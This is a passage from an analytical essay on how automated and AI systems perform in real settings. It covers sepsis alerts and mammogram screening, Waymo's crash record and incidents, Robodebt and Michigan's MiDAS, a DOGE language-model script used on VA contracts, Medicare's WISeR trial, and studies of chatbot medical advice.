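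Another system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) from Johns Hopkins University, has better reported results. In 2022 Roy Adams and colleagues described its use in five hospitals, where clinicians were asked to confirm or dismiss each alert. Patients with sepsis who had not yet received antibiotics were less likely to die in hospital if a clinician confirmed their alert within three hours, even after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were.

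This result is encouraging because it concerns deaths, which no MASAI analysis measured. But the study did not randomly assign patients to a quick or slow response. Staff may have responded faster when the case was clear and easier to treat, or when the ward was less busy, and either could lower the death rate even if the software had no effect. The study is better evidence that a prompt response matters than that TREWS makes staff respond promptly.

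### Why the mammogram software did better

The two systems differed in how well they gathered the cases into a small flagged group. The older Transpara version gave its top score to 10 percent of scans, and those included 78 percent of the cancers found at screening or in the next two years. The Epic model flagged about 18 percent of patients and caught only a third of the sepsis cases. The number of false alarms doesn't explain the difference, because in the Norwegian study screening found cancer in only 5.4 percent of the scans that scored 10, less than half the Epic model's 12 percent.

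One likely reason is that the two systems use different kinds of data. A radiographer takes the same standard views of every woman, usually before anyone suspects that she has cancer, so the images don't reflect a doctor's opinion. A hospital record contains a blood test only if somebody chose to order it, and staff order more tests for patients who worry them, so the pattern of entries partly reflects human judgement.

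Researchers can also establish more reliably who had breast cancer than who had sepsis. A pathologist can confirm breast cancer from a tissue sample, and a cancer registry picks up most of the tumours that screening missed. No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers usually determine afterwards from patients' records who had it. Common definitions count orders for blood cultures and antibiotics as part of the evidence. Doctors' actions can therefore affect both the model's prediction and the diagnosis used to check it.

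Predicting sepsis is also harder than reading mammograms. Sepsis develops over hours, and a useful alert has to come before the signs are obvious, whereas a tumour is often already visible on the mammogram. In MASAI, a false alarm from the software usually led only to a second reading, and about 30 percent of the women the radiologists then recalled had cancer. Alerts on a hospital ward get no such review unless the hospital arranges it.

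We cannot tell how much each of these differences contributed, because nobody has tested the two systems under the same conditions. The images are also only relatively stable. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a screening programme in the United Kingdom where a vendor's recommended cut-off would have led to the recall of 48.3 percent of women. Staff adjusted the cut-off to local scans, which reduced the recall rate to 13.0 percent. Then an upgrade to the mammography machines' software roughly tripled the recall rate, and the programme needed a separate cut-off for each software version.

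## Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and other American cities. Many people used to think driving took too much common sense for a computer to do it. A driver who sees a ball roll out between parked cars, for instance, slows down because she knows a child may run after it. Nobody checks a driverless taxi's decisions before it acts on them, so its crash record is close to a test of AI alone, unlike the Swedish screening trial, in which a radiologist still read every scan.

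### How the car drives

A driverless taxi scans its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software identifies the vehicles, people and traffic signals and places them on a detailed map. It then predicts where each road user might go over the next few seconds, compares possible manoeuvres, and chooses one that makes progress at low risk. The car repeats this cycle many times a second.

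The choice of manoeuvre has to depend on how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Braking hard for a plastic bag may cause a rear-end crash, but failing to brake for a child is far worse, and engineers have to build that difference into the software or its training. The car can slow down for a ball without knowing what children do with balls, if its training data contained enough examples of people appearing from behind parked cars.

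The car can also contact a remote worker. Waymo says these workers give the car extra information in difficult or uncommon situations, and cites an outside audit that still classed the car as autonomous. The workers can help when a street is blocked, but not when a child runs into the road, because there is no time to contact them.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their crashes with police records of passenger vehicle crashes in the same counties, leaving out freeways. Crash rates are higher in dense districts, so it gives more weight to human crash rates in the places where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 32 percent of them are never reported to the police.

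| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals cover only random error, on the assumption that crashes are independent. They exclude any error in the human benchmark, which could be larger. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

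Waymo researchers wrote the main papers behind this method. The papers were reviewed by journals, and the company publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. But a company that chooses its own benchmark still needs an outside check, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, has provided one. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Driverless Waymos had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent (confidence interval 60 to 75 percent). For crashes with a known but non-fatal injury, the reduction was 81 percent (68 to 89 percent).

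The two comparisons use very different benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27 for the wider urban area. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the difference, and much of the rest probably comes from Waymo's weighting towards dense streets. Waymo's cars have a lower injury crash rate than both benchmarks, by 90 and 76 percent, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on which human drivers they are compared with.

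The institute's study isn't fully independent either, since the companies write the crash reports and Waymo supplies the mileage. No other American operator publishes enough mileage for a comparable rate, so these results cannot be extended to Tesla or Amazon's Zoox. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers the two numbers are necessarily equal, because every such crash has one driver who hits and one who is hit.

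Teoh and colleagues estimate that other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. The interval runs from 65 percent less to 3 percent more, so the study can't establish a reduction, but it gives no support to the idea that Waymos cause many extra rear-end crashes by braking oddly.

### Why deaths take longer to judge

Deaths are rare enough that even hundreds of millions of miles may not settle the matter. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. Suppose a fleet has a death rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is

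e^(−rn)

To show with 95 percent confidence that its true death rate is below r per mile, the fleet needs to drive far enough without a death that a rate of r would produce that record at most 5 percent of the time. The required distance in miles, n, is about 3/r. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, who published this calculation in 2016, used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a distance of 275 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over the same distance.

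Waymo reported in mid-2026 that its cars were covering more than 4 million miles a week, so the fleet must have passed 275 million miles in July. But the formula applies only if nobody has died. In September 2025 a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the taxi turned off the road to park. The rider was thrown in front of another car and died in hospital. Crash statistics normally count such a death regardless of fault. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, which the fleet would reach in spring 2027 at its mid-2026 pace. Two deaths raise it to about 578 million.

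The national death rate is also a poor benchmark, because it includes rural roads and freeways. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human-driven vehicles were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo had driven by June. Waymo considers this too few miles for a reliable comparison and does not report deaths separately. The serious-injury figures, which include deaths, are three crashes against an expected 58. This is good evidence that the cars avoid severe crashes in general, but weaker evidence about deaths alone.

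### Slow streets, mild weather and empty cars

Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive. The comparisons leave out freeways for both Waymo and human drivers, and none of the cities in them gets much snow. Within those cities, nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. The human figure may be too low, since the speed limit was missing for almost a quarter of those crashes, but the gap is large. If Waymos spend a larger share of their time on slow streets, some of the reduction in injuries comes from their routes rather than from better driving.

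Nobody can work out how much of Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes comes from its choice of streets, because there is no public record of miles driven at each speed limit. The choice of streets could explain the whole reduction only if human drivers on Waymo's routes crashed less than a fifth as often as human drivers elsewhere in the same districts, which seems unlikely. The crash types also suggest a difference in driving. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where its benchmark predicts 404.

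A taxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to get hurt, which also lowers the injury rate. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 reportable Waymo crashes involved an empty car. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the difference in how often a fairly severe crash injures someone. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This is a good reply, since empty cars cannot explain the reduction in airbag crashes.

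The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, looking at their phones or driving old cars. The insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims with Waymo and found that Waymo's cars still had 90 percent fewer injury claims than people driving recent models. It is harder to compare Waymo's cars with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

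### A person under the car

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main competitor until October 2023. That month in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi, which braked hard but ended up on top of her. The taxi then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise later explained that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it is usually sensible to get out of traffic.

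Cruise stopped its driverless service that month and never restarted it. A human driver might also have lost sight of the woman, but a driver who had just seen her land in front of the car would have been very unlikely to drive on without checking where she was.

A Waymo made something like the opposite mistake in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a teenager opened the door of a moving taxi and got out, and the car braked but rolled onto his foot. The car stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. Staying still after hitting someone would have spared the woman in San Francisco, but it was the wrong response here. A person who understood that someone was trapped under a wheel would have known whether to stay still or move. No public evidence shows whether the Waymo misread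 the situation or had no way to respond to it.

Such cases are a small part of the record. Understanding AI examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Most of the mistakes the Waymos seemed to make involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. One car that wasn't ready for freeways took a wrong turn onto one and stopped just past the entrance ramp. A driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

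Only one of the 78 involved a moving Waymo that hit someone and plausibly shared the blame. In January 2026, a nine-year-old ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The Waymo braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo argues that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. That may be true of a driver who started at the same speed, but a careful person might have been driving more slowly past a school at drop-off time. Two federal agencies are investigating.

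### The school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin's school district had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymos. In one case, a student who had just walked in front of the car was still in the road. Nobody was hurt.

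Waymo's cars often slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove on, as a driver would at an ordinary stop sign. But drivers must stay stopped for as long as a school bus's stop sign is out. Waymo announced a recall in December, which for a software fault means an update. Its safety chief told KSAT that updates completed by 17 November had made the cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school*, 2025).

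Austin officials counted at least five more cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses after the company said it had fixed the problem, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A year later, NHTSA began to investigate whether the recall had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after the update, according to Reuters's *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March 2026. Plenty of human drivers also pass stopped buses illegally, but nobody can check the claim that the cars do better without knowing how many buses each group encounters.

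### Floods, closed lanes and dead traffic lights

Other recalls followed in 2026. In April an empty Waymo slowed down at a flooded road but drove in anyway. Waymo's first remedy for the 3,791 cars affected was to tighten the weather limits and change the maps, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. This kept the cars away from floods without requiring them to recognise one. The precaution is sensible, but it means that a good safety record partly reflects how well people at Waymo anticipate what the car cannot handle.

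Closed freeways proved harder. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* reports at least 13 cases of a Waymo driving onto a closed section, and the company restricted freeway trips while it worked on a fix. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in November California barred the cars from its freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo issued another recall after a crash in which a car followed an officer's hand signals until something blocked its view of the officer. A person would normally assume that an officer who is briefly out of sight is still directing traffic.

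During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out and blocked the road. The company said its cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop, which is correct, but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation. So many cars sent requests at once that the staff's replies were delayed. A fault shared by a whole fleet can therefore do more damage than the same fault in one car.

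### Whether strange errors should count for more

A person injured by a driverless car is no better off because a human driver might have made the same mistake. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Human drivers also fall asleep and drive drunk, and we accept those errors only because we are used to them.

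Someone could still decide that a machine's errors are worse than a human's. Waymo's cars had 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected from human drivers, so each Waymo crash would have to count as much as about 5.6 human ones for the totals to be equal. For serious injury crashes, each would have to count as much as about 19. Few people would weight them that heavily, especially as other drivers caused most of the crashes.

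There is a better case for giving weight to errors that have not yet hurt anyone. The school bus violations have caused no injuries, but a child who trusts the flashing lights will not be watching for a car that stops and then drives on. People on the road predict what a car will do by assuming it drives like a person. A low crash rate on familiar streets is also weak evidence of safety in snow or new cities, where a gap in the software that has been harmless so far may start to cause harm.

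The useful response to such an error depends on where it occurs. Austin's school district asked Waymo to suspend its service from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. A suspension would protect children at bus stops, but it would put many passengers across the city into human-driven cars, which crash more often. Routing Waymo's cars away from bus stops at those hours would remove most of the risk to children and move far fewer passengers into human-driven cars.

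## Automated benefit debts and contract reviews in government

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran an automated system, nicknamed Robodebt, that billed welfare recipients for benefits they had supposedly been overpaid. People who got a Robodebt letter often could not tell whether the debt was right, whereas people involved in a driverless taxi crash can see that something has gone wrong. The government left it to recipients to prove that a debt was wrong.

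### How averaging turned wages into debts

Australian law bases a person's benefit for each fortnight on their earnings in that fortnight, so recipients reported their earnings every two weeks. The tax office had only a total from each employer, often for the whole year. Robodebt divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other 13. She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

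| | Actual income per fortnight | Income after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |

She truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but the system inferred that she had failed to declare A$1,000 every fortnight. If, as a made-up example, her benefit were A$600 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, an income of A$1,000 would entitle her to only A$150. The system would bill her the A$450 difference for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. A 10 percent penalty, which the scheme could add automatically, would bring the bill to A$6,435.

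The employer's total and the woman's own reports were both correct. Averaging gives the right answer for anyone who earns the same amount every fortnight, so it is a shortcut, like relying on the label in the corner of a scan. But people who need benefits often have casual or intermittent work. The Federal Court of Australia concluded in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that ministers and senior officials should have seen this and realised that the system could find an overpayment where there was none.

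### What the department removed

For years before Robodebt, the department compared tax and benefit records, and staff treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), staff picked about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the mismatch, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. Staff sometimes averaged income too, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the average reflected their real income.

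Under Robodebt, the tax figure was enough to create a debt unless the recipient disproved it. The department stopped asking employers for the details and expected recipients to find payslips up to five years old, although its website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. To save staff time, the department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

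Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40 percent of people made contact. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked, and the system averaged people's income when they did not respond. Other people logged in and confirmed the annual total because it was correct, but nobody warned them that the system would then spread it over fortnights when they had not worked. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

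The number of cases had also grown. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the number of files its staff had previously reviewed in a year. It was working through 866,857 mismatches from three past financial years and assumed it could recover money from most of them. But staff had already reviewed the most promising files from those years, so the rest were likely to yield much less.

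### What the courts and the Royal Commission found

By the end of May 2017, an administrative tribunal had rejected averaging as proof of a debt in about 29 cases. The government did not appeal and kept using averaging. In November 2019 it conceded in a test case that a debt calculated by averaging was invalid, and it later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging alone.

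In total, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. We cannot tell from these figures how many people owed nothing. The debts were invalid because the government had no adequate evidence for them, but when officials recalculated some of them from proper records, they found that the person did owe money. Nobody has published an error rate for the whole scheme that could be compared with that of the earlier manual reviews.

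The government withdrew the debts, promised refunds and in November 2020 agreed to pay a further A$112 million to settle a class action. The judge who approved that settlement in 2021 saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. It found that lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would not change.

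The documents allowed the claimants to allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The judge in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration", set aside the earlier settlement orders and approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Because the parties settled, no court has ruled on the new allegation.

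Robodebt began as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts its cost to the government at A$565 million, excluding the new settlement. Many of the harms cannot be measured in money. The 2026 judgment refers to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt, and the settlement allows some of those closest to them to claim for psychiatric illness.

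### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan made a similar mistake with a more serious accusation, fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) checked unemployment claims for fraud and imposed penalties, often without a staff member deciding the case.

People often quote an error rate of 92 or 93 percent for MiDAS. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) traces the first figure to the state auditor, who found that only 8 percent of appeals upheld the fraud finding. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so 92 percent probably overstates the error rate for everyone accused. The second figure, in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from a review of only some of the cases.

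*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) has better figures and covers the 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed.

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Cases that involved an investigator were reversed far less often, but they may have differed from the other cases in other ways. Their 44 percent reversal rate is still very high for accusations of fraud. Earlier that year, when the agency had reviewed about half of the cases with some staff involvement, it reported the reasons for the reversals in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a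 three-month quarter and concluded that she had worked in weeks when she claimed benefits. So the staff had let through the same kind of error that Robodebt made.

The agency said that in most of the reversed fraud findings, people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two records is poor evidence of intent, since people also make honest mistakes on forms. In August 2015 the agency stopped using the computer to decide fraud cases, and it later began refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

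### Whether Robodebt says anything about AI

Robodebt applied an unlawful rule that anyone could work through with a calculator. It did not learn from data or interpret text. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina argues that people failed to judge what a machine could be trusted to do, and that the machine itself did not fail.

A lot of evidence supports this objection. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff also raised debts from tax data when people did not respond. Michigan's investigators accepted averaged wages as well. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six people investigated over Robodebt engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled another department while officials were preparing the proposal for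 Cabinet, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The commission cleared the other four. A more capable system would not have prevented any of this. Government lawyers had warned of the problem in 2014, but the scheme went ahead.

Robodebt therefore can't show that systems without understanding make worse decisions than people. It provides no evidence about how well a language model would assess a benefit claim. A model given the legislation might well have identified that the law requires actual fortnightly income.

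The case is still relevant to delegation. The old procedure did not need a perfect rule, because an officer who saw a mismatch had to find out what had caused it. She could learn from a telephone call that the recipient had only worked until December. When the department removed that step, the rule had to be right for every pattern of work, and nobody had to look at the cases where it was wrong. Automation also made it easy to repeat the mistake hundreds of thousands of times, while each recipient had to search for her own payslips.

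The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route for people to seek review, plain explanations of how automated decisions work, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed a body to audit such systems for fairness and usability. These recommendations would apply equally to a simple formula and to AI. Publishing the rule would have been especially useful for Robodebt, because an expert could have found the flaw in minutes. It is less useful for a language model, because nobody can predict the model's answers from its instructions, even if they can read them.

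### A language model and the veterans' contracts

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals for military veterans and pays them benefits. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used a language model to look for contracts that the VA could do without. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care, wrote the script for this search with help from AI. ProPublica obtained the script and described it in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025) and a follow-up article on the prompts.

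The script gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. The model's instructions were to label a contract "munchable", meaning dispensable, if the work was several layers removed from the care of veterans. They were also to keep direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse, and necessary consultants whose work the VA's own staff could not take over. But the script did not define "necessary" or give the model any information about what the VA's staff could do.

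One contract paid for maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model extracted none of the required details, treated the contract as one for administrative support, and labelled it "munchable". A person who was missing the same details would have had good reason to read the rest of the file.

The model also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found that in some cases the model had picked an irrelevant number from the page, and in others it had received an outdated version of the contract. The correct values were already in a public database, so a language model was not needed to find them.

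The script marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". ProPublica confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of these, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research and another to analyse blood samples for a research project. The script may not have caused these cancellations, because the VA was cutting contracts anyway and officials may have had other reasons.

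The VA's press secretary, Peter Kasperowicz, defended the review as a commonsense precedent. He said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each contract several times before the department cancelled or reduced it. He also said the VA would not end a contract for services to veterans, or for work it could not do itself, without a plan to replace it. Lavingia told ProPublica that mistakes had surely been made and that he "would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says".

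If the staff reviews were thorough, the script only produced a list of contracts to check, and wrong labels mainly wasted time. It is unknown how much the reviews corrected, and a formal review can fail when the reviewer lacks the time or information to disagree. A fair test would have had staff judge a random sample of contracts without seeing the labels, including some that the model had marked to keep.

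The script is a better test of a language model than Robodebt, but still an imperfect one. A current model with the full contract would probably make far fewer mistakes about its value and purpose. But it still could not tell from the contract whether the VA had a technician who could service the lifts, or settle how much medical research the department should give up to save money. Someone has to find out the first and decide the second, and the script's instructions contained neither answer.

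### Prior authorisation in Medicare

In January 2026, the American health insurance programme Medicare, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over, began a trial that gives AI a role in decisions about individual patients. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers selected treatments in six states, including some skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. It applies to traditional Medicare, which has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. Under the trial, a doctor can either request approval in advance (prior authorisation) or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays.

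Under WISeR, private technology companies handle the requests with AI and other software, but only a licensed clinician can decide that a treatment does not meet Medicare's coverage criteria. Doctors can resubmit a denied request, and patients keep their usual right to appeal if Medicare refuses a claim. WISeR excludes emergency care and treatments that would be dangerous to delay. People could appeal against a Robodebt too, but the Australian department aimed to raise most of those debts without staff deciding each case. WISeR's coverage criteria also exist independently of the software.

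The payment rules are more worrying because Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent. If a company's share were 10 percent, preventing a $20,000 procedure would earn it $2,000, whether or not the patient needed the procedure. The clinician who signs the denial works for that company. Medicare adjusts the payments for quality and can audit the decisions, which should reduce the temptation to deny too much, but the company still gets part of the savings from a wrong denial, while the patient suffers the consequences.

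A fall in spending during the programme's first months would be weak evidence that its decisions are good. Medicare would save money whether doctors stopped performing useless operations or patients who needed treatment gave up after a denial. Appeals reveal only some of the mistakes, because many patients never appeal.

Medicare could learn much more by having independent doctors review a random sample of WISeR's approvals and denials. The health department's inspector general did a similar review of private Medicare plans and reported in 2022 that 13 percent of the denied requests in its sample had met Medicare's coverage rules. Reviewing WISeR the same way would give an error rate for denials that could be compared with that figure. Following the patients afterwards would show whether the denials spared them needless procedures or left them without treatment that would have helped.

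## Medical advice from language models

Language models can pass medical licensing exams, but the exam questions come with a description of the patient already written. A person who asks a chatbot about a headache has to decide which symptoms to mention, whereas a doctor would ask about the ones she left out. Knowing what to ask is part of a doctor's judgement, because no fixed rule determines which question will matter for a particular patient. A model can therefore do very well on written cases and still be of little use to someone describing her own illness.

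### The same models with and without people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might involve.

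Participants had to choose a level of care and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the models the full text of the scenarios and asked them the same questions.

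| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people using the models named one, about 47 percent of the control group did.

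The scoring probably exaggerates how much better the models were than their users at naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition on the list was relevant, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list had more chances to be right. The level of care is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one option. The models alone averaged 56.3 percent correct, and the participants, including the control group, about 43 percent. The gap is smaller here, and the models were not very good at judging how soon to get help, which is the question that matters most to a patient.

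### Where information went missing

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations between users and the models, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out details the model needed, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any more symptoms. Several users mostly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to discuss.

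The models made mistakes of their own. One built its answer around the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the illness. Another recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and then the Australian emergency line. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

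More information was lost between the model's reply and the user's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7 percent were correct. Users therefore did hardly better than someone picking from the model's suggestions at random. Choosing well requires knowing which condition fits best and which is too dangerous to ignore, and most people turn to a chatbot because they don't know that.

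Standard tests of medical chatbots did not reveal the problem. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80 percent on a topic where its users scored below 20 percent. They also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

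The participants were not ill and were passing on symptoms from a written case. A real patient would have more reason to take care and could answer questions the case did not cover, but would not have a tidy written description of the symptoms to copy from. We cannot tell which difference matters more. The three models are also two years old, and newer ones may be much better at asking for missing details, so the percentages are probably out of date. A developer who claims to have solved the problem would still need to show this in tests with real users, because it did not appear in exams or in tests with simulated patients.

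Medical training does not necessarily close the gap. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written cases and doctors without it scored 74 percent, while the model alone scored 92 percent. These doctors knew which details mattered, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain why the model helped them so little. The trial was the only randomised one of open-ended diagnosis in his review, which covered literature up to August 2026, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

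### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a public service meant, among other things, to advise people how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this advice. The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with symptoms only and one that added findings such as blood tests. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. This gave 16 variants of each of the 60 descriptions, and 960 responses in total.

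Three doctors set the right level of urgency. Half of the descriptions had a single right answer, with these results:

| Right advice | Descriptions | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 48.4% |

When ChatGPT Health misjudged mild illnesses, it mostly advised people to see a doctor they did not need, and never sent them to an emergency department. Its errors with emergencies were far more serious. In 33 of 64 responses (52 percent), it advised someone who needed emergency care to see a doctor within a day or two, an error called under-triage.

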